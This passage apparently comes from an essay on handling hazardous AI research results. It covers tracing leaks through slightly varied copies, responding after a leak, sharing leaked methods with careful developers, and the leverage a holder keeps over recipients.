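If the holder shares the method with several recipients, it can give each a copy with small, harmless differences. It can then trace a leaked copy to the recipient it came from, although this doesn't work if somebody passes the idea on in conversation.

After a leak, the holder's first job is to find out how far the result has spread. If only one outsider has it, a private request to keep it secret may still work. A public attempt to suppress it may attract more readers than the leak did, which is why Conjecture advises against trying to make public information private again.

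If a method has already leaked to careless developers, withholding it from careful ones mostly prevents them from using it for safety. The organisation that holds the method can then share it with careful developers, publish its known weaknesses, and perhaps release a defence against the most likely misuse.

An organisation that shares a result has more power over a recipient that still needs something from it. A laboratory that runs a method for a company can stop the same day if the company breaks the terms, but if it has handed over the code, it can only refuse to send the next version.
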